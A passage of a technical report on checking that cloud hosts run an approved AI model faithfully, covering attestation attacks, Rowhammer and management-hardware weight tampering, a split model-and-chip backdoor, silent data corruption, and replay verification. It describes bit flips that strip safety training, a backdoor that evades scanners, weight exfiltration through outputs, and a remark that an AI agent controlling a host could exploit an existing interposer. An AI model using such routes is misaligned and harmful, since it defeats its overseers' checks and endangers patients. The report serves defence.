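| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | None | Forged AMD reports, debug mode | Firmware, November–December 2025 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | Price of the card | Forged AMD reports, full access to memory | Security firmware, August 2026; platform firmware due December 2026 |
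| StackWarp | Hypervisor, with hyperthreading on | None | Control of running software, no forged report | Microcode from July 2025 |

Exploiting the software flaws costs nothing and leaves no hardware behind, but AMD can repair them, and a customer can often check for the repair. The flaws are harder to deal with before a fix exists. From August to late November 2025, at least one research group could forge AMD reports that no verifier had reason to doubt, so an attestation report saved from those months is weaker evidence than it seemed at the time.

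### "Outside the threat model"

The manufacturers do not dispute the physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that Intel still considers such attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Both companies made the same argument about DDRop.

Scope is only part of the explanation. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another flaw that required physical access. AMD also placed that flaw outside its threat model, but mitigated it anyway. TEE.fail differs because its weakness is in the memory encryption circuits, and Intel indicated to the researchers that no microcode update can change those.

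The manufacturers' position is reasonable when the attacker is an outsider. Someone who breaks into the cloud company over the internet cannot plug a board into a server, and the company has good reason to keep strangers out of its buildings. Encrypted memory and attestation still limit the damage a remote intruder can do through the hypervisor, provided the machine has the latest fixes.

Treating physical attacks as out of scope fails when the operator is the suspect, because the cloud company owns the building, employs the technicians and decides who opens the racks. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the purpose of TEEs is to separate who runs the chip from who secures it. If physical attacks are out of scope, whoever runs the chip still has to secure the room it is in. Chuang and colleagues found that manufacturers design server TEEs for data centres with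 a trusted operator, while many applications use them specifically to avoid trusting the operator.

How much this matters to the hospital depends on its host. A large cloud company would be risking its whole business to save some computing costs, and several employees would probably have to keep the secret. A small reseller has less to lose. An honest company's servers can also be compromised. De Meulemeester and colleagues list a rogue contractor, a board planted during shipping, and a government that compels access as ways to install a DDRop device. The attacker needs physical access only once, because everything afterwards runs in software. An AI agent that gained control of the host could not install an interposer, but it could use one already there, or an unpatched software flaw.

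### Possible remedies

The remedy available now is to control physical access to the processor. After TEE.fail, some services began checking that a processor is in a known cloud data centre, and others planned to accept only listed processors in places they consider secure. These checks would stop a reseller from presenting a stolen key from a machine elsewhere. They do much less for a customer who distrusts the data centre's owner, because the owner still has physical access to the server. A hospital, for example, could keep the server on its own premises, but the model's developer would then have to trust the hospital not to attack the hardware and steal the weights. An independent site with inspected seals might satisfy both, but it would cost more than either would pay for an ordinary service.

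Better memory encryption would remove the need for some of this trust if it fixed both gaps. Freshness checks would defeat DDRop, but an interposer that only reads could still exploit repeated ciphertexts. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers who developed Battering RAM, an earlier attack that used a $50 device on an older type of memory, concluded that a defence would need a fundamental redesign of memory encryption. Chuang and colleagues call for more research into doing this at server scale. Any solution will come in new processors, so existing machines will stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

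Testing the memory at boot is cheaper but less reliable. The Battering RAM device behaves normally while the server starts and interferes only later, so it passes Intel's and AMD's start-up checks. Older interposers for current memory had to slow it down, which an alert operator might notice, but DDRop does not slow it down. Mior defeats a start-up check without special hardware, because the attacker controls the device that supplies the answers.

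A manufacturer could also make the wires hard to reach. Tamper-resistant packaging encloses a chip so that opening it is difficult or leaves evidence. AMD's Versal TR is packaged this way, but it belongs to a line of programmable chips separate from the EPYC server processors in these attacks. To stop an interposer, the enclosure would have to include the memory as well as the processor, because an interposer sits in the memory socket, outside the processor's package. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs already have their memory inside the package, which leaves no socket for an interposer, though a well-equipped attacker might still open the package.

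### Attestation signatures after December 2026

All these attacks bypass the mathematics of the signature. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) raised the possibility that the mathematics itself might be vulnerable. AI companies had privately told the government about weaknesses in existing cryptography, and the agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA's description of a "significant threat" and a joint government statement that recent AI advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat".

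Officials have not said which algorithms are affected, but a US official said the warning concerns a different discovery from the lattice research Anthropic published that week, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. There is no public evidence that anyone can forge an attestation signature this way. There is some reason to worry, because the Intel key that TEE.fail extracted was an elliptic-curve key, and experts in the same article named 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography as a likely target for quantum computers within a few years. They also thought AI was increasing the risk.

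If someone learned to calculate such a private key from the public key in its certificate, they could forge reports without access to a server. The manufacturer's root key, which certifies all the others, would be the most valuable target because its holder could issue certificates for chips that do not exist. A report that the hospital had already checked against a fresh nonce would remain good evidence, but one that a regulator first saw years later would be good evidence only if an independent party had recorded its hash before forgery became possible.

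Replacing the algorithms may mean replacing the chips. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes an NSA warning that the cryptography in hardware roots of trust "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime". MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency's instructions include prioritizing quantum-resistant roots of trust and planning for new hardware where necessary. These instructions do not apply to a hospital, but a hospital that signs a long hosting contract faces the same problem. Eurasia Review's *The NSA's Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys* (2026) recommends that buyers of long-lived critical systems write tested and costed cryptographic upgrades into the contract.

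## Corrupted weights and faulty arithmetic

After the attested machine loads the model, the weights stay in memory for days or weeks, and the chip multiplies by them for every token it generates. During that time, an attack or a hardware fault can change the weights or cause errors in the multiplication.

### What one flipped bit does

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number in a format called FP16. One bit holds the sign, five hold an exponent and ten hold a fraction. For nearly all weights, the value is

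value = ± 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024)

FP16 stores a weight of 0.02 as the nearest value it can represent, 2^(−6) × 1.2803, using an exponent field of 9 (01001 in binary) and a fraction field of 287. If the first exponent bit flips, the field becomes 25 (11001) and the weight becomes 2^10 × 1.2803, or about 1,311. An activation of 3 that used to contribute 0.06 to the next layer now contributes 3,933. If the last bit of the fraction flips instead, the weight only moves from 0.02000 to 0.01999, and probably nobody would notice.

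The damage also depends on the activation that the weight multiplies. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) randomly flipped about three in every 10,000 weight bits in a small language model that stores its weights as 8-bit integers. Most of the 500 trials barely affected the model's predictions, but 26 ruined them. Liu and Chen traced some of these failures to single bits. The corrupted weights all multiplied the same input channel, where activations reached about 6, while those in neighbouring channels stayed within about 0.2 of zero. The error in the output is the change in the weight times the activation, so a flip there did roughly 30 times as much damage as the same flip in a neighbouring channel.

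An attacker would choose which bits to flip. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, searched for the most damaging ones in compressed Qwen and DeepSeek models. Flipping one group of chosen bits reduced average accuracy to 5.2%, compared with 57.3% for random bits. AI agents judged many of the outputs, so the paper's more dramatic claims about malicious answers need confirmation. Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, cite other attacks that needed only 5 to 25 bit flips to bypass a language model's safety training. A model damaged in that way might still write fluent patient summaries, and a doctor would have little reason to suspect the damage.

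### Rowhammer on GPUs

Memory chips store each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. Repeatedly opening one row makes the rows beside it leak charge. If a cell leaks too much before the memory next refreshes it, its bit flips. Researchers call this Rowhammer, and it lets a program change data it has no permission to write.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (*GPUHammer*, 2025) were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000 workstation GPU. They found only eight bits that could be flipped in the four memory banks they tested. An attacker and a victim took turns using the same card, and the attacker arranged for the victim's model to be loaded into memory containing one of those bits. When the flip hit the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight, the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet50 fell from 80.26% to 0.08%, no better than guessing among 1,000 categories.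 Flips in the fraction bits lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

That attack needed a shared card with its error correction turned off. NVIDIA's confidential mode assigns whole GPUs to one virtual machine, which prevents the attack. But *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that two cloud providers rent out workstation cards with error correction off by default. GPUBreach and two other attacks from April 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, flip bits in the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data is. According to The Hacker News, GPUBreach can take full control of the host computer this way. An attacker with that control can rewrite any unprotected data on the machine, so they no longer need to find a weak bit where the right weight is stored.

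NVIDIA's recommended defence was to turn error correction on. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) showed that this is not enough on the same A6000. The attack hammered the rows next to the target harder than the decoy rows that distract the memory's built-in protection, and caused up to 500 times as many bit flips as the best earlier attack. With error correction on, four banks produced 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair. These errors occurred about once an hour, and each one makes the card unusable until someone resets it.

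There was also one silent error. Three bits flipped in the same block, and the hardware treated them as a single flip, changed a fourth bit and recorded a successful repair. The team used this error to take control of the host.

The hospital's H100 is probably safe from this for now, because data-centre GPUs use a different kind of memory, HBM, and GPUThor caused no flips on the HBM cards tested. Earlier laboratory work did flip bits in an older version of HBM outside a GPU, so HBM is not immune in principle. Sims notes in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that nobody has reported a Rowhammer attack in the wild.

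### Rewriting weights through the management hardware

Servers contain small computers that run independently of the main processor. A baseboard management controller lets staff restart or repair the server remotely, and a data processing unit handles its network traffic. Some of these devices can read and write the server's memory directly, so an attacker who controls one can change any number of weights.

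In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated this on an NVIDIA platform. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, one altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. In another test, the attack greatly raised the probability that a model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The attack took less than a minute, and users saw no sign of it.

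The attacker first needs network access to one of the small computers, and certain security settings must be off. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections can block them. Two independent experts who reviewed the work for CNN found it credible. In the talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Lyakhov describes a similar route from Eclypsium's research, in which the attacker bypasses the start-up checks on NVIDIA's BlueField 3 data processing unit and then attacks the host's memory from it.

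Network access may not be hard to get. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* describes a scan that found roughly 51,000 devices responding to management requests on the open internet. After the security researcher HD Moore disclosed new flaws in August 2026, about one in three controllers on companies' internal networks was open to attack without a cracked password.

Protected virtual machines are designed partly to stop other devices from reaching a customer's memory, so the hospital's attested machine should resist this attack better than an ordinary server, unless the attacker can also break the processor's protection.

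### A backdoor split between model and chip

Someone can also build the fault into the chip by adding a malicious circuit, called a hardware Trojan, during design or manufacture. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between the model and two hardware Trojans.

The attacker first alters the model so that a trigger, such as a small square on an image, produces unusually high activations in at most three neurons (single units of the network). The model still classifies the image correctly. On a doctored chip, one circuit monitors a few bits of those activations. When the activations cross a threshold, a second circuit raises the score of the attacker's chosen category.

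The altered model gave the attacker's answer for at most 0.6% of images with the trigger when run on its own, and for 93% to 100% when run on the doctored chip. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, two programs that scan models for backdoors, found nothing because there was no misclassification or obvious anomaly in the weights to detect. Retraining the model did not remove the backdoor.

Comparing hashes would reveal the altered neurons only if the reference hash came from a clean version. A regulator who tested the altered model on ordinary hardware would see it behave normally and might approve it, in which case its hash would match the reference. Running the same image on another company's chip would expose the Trojan only if the image contained the trigger.

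So far this is a threat mainly to specialised devices. The experiments used image classifiers and circuit designs, not manufactured chips, and the threat model excludes general-purpose GPUs. A hospital has more reason to worry about a portable scanner with a custom chip than about a language model in a data centre. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, co-author Swarup Bhunia expects the triggering method to also work on language models on custom chips, and suggests monitoring a model's internal behaviour while it runs.

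### Faults that nobody intended

Chips also make mistakes without an attacker. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong number and nothing reports an error. Manufacturing defects, wear and cosmic radiation can cause it.

The best-known rates of silent data corruption come from very large training runs. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, and attributes six of them to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google's engineers expected such errors to affect training every week or two.

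Meta's figure averages about one event per 400 years of running a single GPU, but the faults are not spread evenly. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) estimated that Google had a few defective processor cores in every several thousand machines, and a defective core can make errors repeatedly. A hospital that rents one GPU might never encounter the problem, but if the cloud company assigned it a bad chip, some answers could be wrong every week. Meta's count of six also includes only the events that somebody identified.

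Errors during training can end up in the finished model. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, compared faulty machines with healthy ones running the same training. The individual errors were mostly small, but the models drifted towards different final weights. Hashes taken later would not reveal the damage, just as they would not reveal a backdoor planted during training.

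#### Anthropic's three bugs

Software can produce wrong answers even when the weights and chips are sound, as three bugs at Anthropic did in August and September 2025. The first mistakenly sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The second, a configuration error introduced on August 25, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an English answer.

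The third bug, the one that dropped the most likely token, came from a mismatch in precision. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, ran some operations in 32 bits. Probabilities of 0.3001 and 0.3002 are equal when rounded to 16 bits, but not in 32 bits. Operations that should have identified the same token as most likely sometimes identified different ones, and the most likely token disappeared from the draw.

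Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes is probably only part of why ordinary evaluations were slow to reveal the bugs. The bugs may also have lowered test scores too little to distinguish from chance variation. If a bug affects 0.8% of requests, as the first one initially did, and spoils half of those answers, a test score would fall by 0.4 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions that the model normally gets 80% right, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points.

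The bugs also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints did not point to one cause. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company later replaced the faulty selection step with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency, and planned to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

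### Checking the model while it runs

#### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits, called check bits, alongside the data. The A6000 appears to use one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data, which lets the hardware repair any single flipped bit and detect any two. Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3–10% on AI workloads, and the check bits take up about 6% of the memory.

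GPUThor showed that three bit flips can defeat error-correcting memory. This kind of memory also doesn't stop an attack like Eclypsium's, because it calculates new check bits for whatever a device writes. It doesn't detect multiplication errors either. Administrators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, though in the GPUThor tests the card's counter became unreliable after a few thousand.

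#### Hashing the weights again

Hashing the weights in memory at intervals detects any change that is still there when the hash runs. It does not detect a change that an attacker reverses before the next hash, or a fault in the activations or the arithmetic.

Hashing a large model after every answer would be slow, so the host has to choose how often to do it. Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that long intervals between hashes can be safe because Rowhammer attacks take so much time and effort. But most of that time is spent finding usable bits, which an attacker can sometimes do in advance. The search in GPUThor took about four days, while the final stage took less than two minutes. If the cloud company hashed the weights once an hour, the hospital could receive almost an hour of wrong answers before anyone knew.

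#### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Most of a model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Huang and Abraham described a cheap way to check this in 1984. Let A hold the activations, B the weights, and C = AB the result. Each entry of C is

C_ij = Σ_k A_ik B_kj

Adding up row i of C and changing the order of the sums gives

Σ_j C_ij = Σ_k A_ik (Σ_j B_kj)

So the row sums of C must equal A times the row sums of B. By the same argument, the column sums of C must equal the column sums of A times B. For example:

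```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 43  50 |
```

The row sums of B are 11 and 15. Multiplying A by them gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, which match the row sums of C. The column sums of A are 4 and 6. Multiplying them by B gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72, which match the column sums of C.

Now suppose a faulty circuit returns 58 instead of 50. The second row adds up to 101 instead of 93, and the second column to 80 instead of 72. The error must be where that row and column cross, and subtracting 8 corrects it. When multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the two checks add about 0.05% more multiplications, although reading the extra data also takes time.

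A corrupted weight is harder to catch. If the 8 in B flips to 12 before the multiplication, C is the correct product of A and the wrong B, so checksums calculated from the corrupted B will match C. The host therefore has to save the row sums of B while the weights are known to be good. Multiplying A by the saved sums, 11 and 15, still gives 41 and 93 as the expected row sums of C, but the actual row sums are now 49 and 109.

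The check can miss errors that cancel out. For example, an attacker could change the second row of B from 7 and 8 to 9 and 6, which leaves its sum at 15. The check also misses small errors because it needs a tolerance for rounding. It does not cover steps other than matrix multiplication, such as sampling the next token.

#### A test prompt with a known result

LM-Fix uses the model to check itself. When the host installs the model, it runs a fixed test prompt and stores a reference for the final layer's output. It later runs the same prompt again, after each answer or at intervals, and any difference indicates a fault. Tahmasivand and colleagues tested ten language models with 500,000 random single-bit flips each. A longer test prompt caught more flips but took more time:

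| Length of test prompt | Single flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 40 tokens | 81.0–99.6% | 0.6–1.5% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8–99.9% | 3.5–28.9% |

The paper recommends 200 tokens and reports a detection rate of more than 94%, which is about the average for the ten models at that length. Five of the models fell below that rate, and only one exceeded 99%. The missed flips were mostly in the least significant bits and had no meaningful effect on how well the models predicted text. LM-Fix also caught all the targeted attacks that the team tried on one model, which used 5 to 25 flips.

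The check may miss an intermittent fault. It would also miss a HAMLOCK backdoor, because the test prompt would not contain the trigger, and it would have missed Anthropic's token-dropping bug, because it happens before the software draws a token. The check also requires the machine to produce exactly the same numbers each time, so a harmless software update could set off an alarm.

#### Making flips less harmful

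Liu and Chen try to limit the damage instead of detecting it. Their method mixes the activation channels so that no single channel is unusually large, and applies the reverse mixing to the weights. If X holds the activations, W the weights, and Q is a matrix for which QQᵀ = I (the identity matrix, which leaves numbers unchanged), then

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The result is the same apart from rounding, but a bad weight no longer multiplies an extreme activation. The tested models had no failures in 1,000 trials of random corruption. On an H200, the method slowed prompt processing by 5.2–14.1% and token generation by 0.5–9.8%. It doesn't protect some numbers, including the scale factors that convert 8-bit weights back to their real values. It also changes the stored weights, so the regulator would have to approve and hash the converted version.

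#### Who runs the checks

A dishonest cloud company could switch off these defences and report that every check had passed. Attestation can show that the approved checking program was loaded, but the hospital then depends on the same hardware for both the answer and the check. To avoid that dependence, someone else has to repeat at least part of the calculation on a different machine.

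## Checking an output by computing it again

In a replay, the verifier runs a prompt and the cloud company's answer through its own trusted copy of the approved model and compares the results.

The verifier feeds the prompt and the claimed answer into the model together, and the model calculates what it would have predicted at each position, given the claimed text up to that point. If the verifier generated a second answer instead, a single different token would ruin the comparison, because "the patient should stop" and "the patient should reduce" lead to different sentences. A GPU can process all the positions in the claimed answer at once, and *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this is often three to five times faster than generating the text one token at a time.

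### Why two correct runs can disagree

The obvious test is to demand identical numbers from both machines, but honest machines often fail it, because they round differently when they add numbers in a different order. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add a = 1,230, b = 4 and c = 4:

```
(a + b) + c:   1,230 + 4 = 1,234, rounds to 1,230
               1,230 + 4 = 1,234, rounds to 1,230

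a + (b + c):   4 + 4 = 8
               1,230 + 8 = 1,238, rounds to 1,240
```

Real chips keep more digits, but they also add thousands of numbers to produce one activation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes adding the same eight numbers in random orders and getting 102 different totals.

On a busy server, the order of the additions depends mostly on how many requests the chip is handling. The serving software groups requests into a batch and divides up the sums in the way that is fastest for that batch size. A doctor's question might share the chip with two others at night and sixty at noon, and the results can vary because of that difference. Thinking Machines Lab found that a GPU repeating the same multiplication on the same data returned the same bits every time, which is evidence against the common explanation that results vary because the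 chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order.

The lab sent a large Qwen model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The temperature was zero, so the software always picked the most likely token and chance should have played no part. The model still produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

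That difference is harmless, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* warns that in reasoning models a small early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites tests in which accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens, across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. An auditor who demanded exact matches without knowing the batch size would frequently accuse honest hosts.

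### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Token-DiFR, the main method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, allows for rounding but leaves the cloud company little other freedom. It relies on how serving software draws tokens. The model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, which is higher for more likely tokens. Many programs, including the widely used vLLM, then add random noise to every logit and choose the token with the highest total. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, this procedure selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it.

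The software generates this noise from a seed, so a verifier with the same seed can recreate it. For each token i, the verifier computes

z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

where ℓ_i is the logit from the trusted copy, T is the temperature and g_i is the recreated noise. The score of the token that the cloud company returned is

score = max(z) − z(claimed)

Suppose the model is choosing the next word of its advice on warfarin, the temperature is 1, and there are only three candidates:

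| Token | Logit | Noise | Total z | Score if claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoid | 2.0 | −0.3 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| monitor | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0 |
| safe | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

An honest host returns "monitor", which scores 0. A host that returns "avoid" instead scores 0.4, which is more than a rounding difference of 0.01 could explain. A test based only on probabilities would not flag "avoid", because it is the model's most likely word, with a probability of about 56%. Rounding can also make an honest host return a different word. If the two highest totals had been 2.10 and 2.09, rounding could have swapped them, but the score would have been only 0.01.

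Since one token is weak evidence, the verifier caps extreme scores, averages over many tokens and flags the batch if the average exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold by measuring the averages of machines considered honest, so somebody has to decide which machines count. On one model, Karvonen and colleagues found that a standard program from the company Hugging Face differed from vLLM about as much as a deliberate cut in precision did, and they left the Hugging Face program out of the honest group for their main results.

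#### What it detected

The team tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using 2,000 prompts and about a million output tokens for each configuration. The honest runs varied the type and number of GPUs. Each faulty run changed one setting. Two of the changes were forms of quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and money, usually with some loss of accuracy. More than 98% of the tokens from honest runs matched the verifier's choice exactly.

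The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. Each figure is an AUC, the probability that a faulty batch scores higher than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Change | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
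| Saved results for earlier tokens stored in 8 bits | 0.9218 | 0.9786 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5561 | 0.6235 | 0.7688 |

The 0.9993 for 4-bit weights slightly overstates how well the check works, because it covers thresholds with any rate of false alarms. When the team allowed at most 1% false alarms, the figure at 300 tokens fell to 0.977. It reached 1.0000 at 1,000 tokens, which is still only a few answers. The small change in temperature was hard to detect because honest runs on different GPUs already differed from one another. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

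Knowing the seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler test that needs no seed measures how unlikely the returned tokens are under the trusted model, on average. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until its average matched the original's. The simpler test then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

They also simulated a rare sampling fault, similar to the bugs that Anthropic took weeks to find in 2025. Once in every hundred tokens, the software ignored the model's probabilities and picked at random from the top few candidates. On the 30-billion-weight Qwen model, the average score missed this fault when the pick was between the top two. Counting only the rare, very large scores detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens, so a verifier would benefit from calculating several statistics from the same replay.

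#### Auditing public services

The provider has to disclose how it draws tokens and let the customer set the seed. At temperature zero there is no noise to recreate, so anyone with the weights can already run the test without this cooperation. In November 2025 the team audited five public services that hosted Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's outputs were close to the full-precision model, and Silicon Flow's resembled the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra wrapped each prompt in an older standard format, which probably explains much of their difference, so a large difference does not prove that the model is worse. A dishonest host could also pass such an audit by running the real model only for requests at temperature zero.

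### Fingerprints of activations

Comparing tokens can miss a damaged model, because it may choose the same token as the approved one. Its activations will usually still differ, so some methods have the provider save a compressed record of them, called a fingerprint, for the verifier to check against its own computation.

TOPLOC, an earlier method, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer. Karvonen and colleagues say that its single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as quantization. Their alternative, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the list of activations a by a random matrix P that both sides generate from a shared seed:

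f = P a

This step shrinks a list of thousands of numbers to a few dozen or fewer while roughly preserving the distances between lists. The provider sends the shortened list, f, and the verifier computes its own version. A large distance between the two indicates a fault. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, or about 0.985 with false alarms limited to 1%. With four tokens, detection was perfect. For the same accuracy, the provider sent 25–75% less data than with TOPLOC.

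A fingerprint shows that the approved model produces certain activations when given the text, but unlike Token-DiFR, it does not show that the model wrote the text. A dishonest host could write "this antibiotic is safe with warfarin" itself, run the sentence through the approved model, and send the resulting fingerprint, which would match. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a host that wants to save money gains little this way, because it still has to run the expensive model. By their own estimate, though, processing a finished text is several times cheaper than generating it, so the host might still save some money. A host that wants to change the advice would hardly care about the cost. The team recommends using both methods together when the stakes are high.

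### Stealing weights through the answers

The tolerance for rounding leaves the server a little freedom in its choice of words. An attacker who controls the server could use that freedom to encode pieces of the model's weights in the answers, then collect them by sending ordinary requests. The answers would still read normally.

An attacker could steal a model's weights by hiding them in its outputs. Replaying the computation with a known seed limits how much can be hidden, because in most positions only one token is acceptable. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* scores outputs this way and reports that, on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could hide less than 0.5% of the information they could hide without the check, which would slow the theft by a factor of more than 200.

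### Reproducing every bit

Removing the tolerance altogether would close that channel, and it may be more practical than it looked in 2025. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran unmodified versions of two common programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, on several kinds of NVIDIA GPU. When the conditions were the same, repeated runs gave identical results down to the last bit, even on different physical cards of the same model. The verifier needs a record of:

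- the model of GPU
- the exact weights, in the format that the host used
- how the host split the model across GPUs
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at every step

Of the details a verifier needs to repeat the model's computation, only the batch size normally changes while the service runs, and logging it adds one whole number per step. To check the sampling too, the verifier also needs the seed and the sampling settings.

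This fits with the lab's 80 different answers. The variation looks random to a customer who cannot see the server's load, but a verifier with the log can reproduce it. The rounding can therefore help show whether the host ran the software it claimed. In one test, moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of NVIDIA's CUDA software changed the activations by 1–5%, so a host that lied about its software would probably fail the check. The provider can also store a hash of one late activation vector instead of a fingerprint, because the verifier no longer has to tolerate harmless differences.

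#### Exceptions

Some software really is unpredictable because it uses atomic additions, in which each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of the additions, and therefore the result, can change from run to run. Cankaya found atomic additions in certain routines that unpack weights stored as small integers. One 8-billion-weight Qwen model gave varying results with one such routine and identical results with another. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token. Of those tested, only Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not repeat its results exactly, also because of atomic additions. Training software uses atomic additions more often, but the experiments did not cover training.

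#### Replay without a GPU

An auditor may not own the same type of GPU as the host, or may not want to trust it. Cankaya therefore wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. The program copies the order in which the GPU's circuits add numbers, and uses a 4-gigabyte table of the GPU's outputs for one approximate function. In tests on Qwen3-4B, it matched all 71 million intermediate values from one attention block on a 4,000-token input. It also matched every value from the model's other main type of block on four kinds of GPU.

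The emulator does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the largest models, although Cankaya expects them to need no new kinds of arithmetic. It covers only NVIDIA chips. On the H100's generation, NVIDIA's library sometimes uses secret routines for inputs under about 250 tokens, which could include a short question from a doctor.

#### Making the batch size irrelevant

A provider can instead use batch-invariant software, which adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With it, all 1,000 of the Feynman answers were identical. In September 2025, however, it was much slower than standard software. A job that took Thinking Machines Lab 26 seconds with standard software took 55 seconds with the lab's first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports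 an average slowdown of 34.35% in another serving program and recommends the batch-invariant mode mainly for debugging.

The overhead has probably fallen since then. According to Cankaya, the Chinese company DeepSeek says its V4 models use batch-invariant routines with minimal overhead. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the server generates text at full speed, checks it with a fixed procedure and goes back if the results differ. A host could use this method only for requests that need it, such as audits. But neither LLM-42 nor Thinking Machines Lab's routines guarantee the same bits on a different type of GPU, so the verifier still has to use the same type as the host or emulate it.

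### How many answers to check

Replaying every answer would add a large fraction to the cost of the service, so the verifier checks a random sample. Suppose a share q of the answers is bad. The chance that one randomly chosen answer is good is 1 − q. If the verifier picks n answers independently, the chance that all of them are good is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of catching at least one bad answer is

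1 − (1 − q)^n

If q = 1% of answers are wrong and the verifier checks n = 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This chance does not depend on the total number of answers, so 300 checks work as well for a cloud company with a billion answers as for a hospital with 50,000, provided that the company cannot predict which answers the verifier will pick.

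The formula assumes that replay always recognises a bad answer. That is reasonable for exact comparison, but a statistical test might recognise only a fraction d of them, and the chance becomes 1 − (1 − qd)^n. If d is one half, 300 checks catch the cheating only 78% of the time. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses a close approximation to find the number of queries needed for a chosen risk δ of missing the cheating:

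n = ln(1/δ) / (qd)

For a 5% risk with q = 1% and d = one half, that comes to about 600.

False alarms accumulate too. A test that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers would produce about three alarms in 300 checks of an honest host. A verifier that uses a statistical test should therefore pool the scores, as Token-DiFR does, or set a much stricter threshold for each answer.

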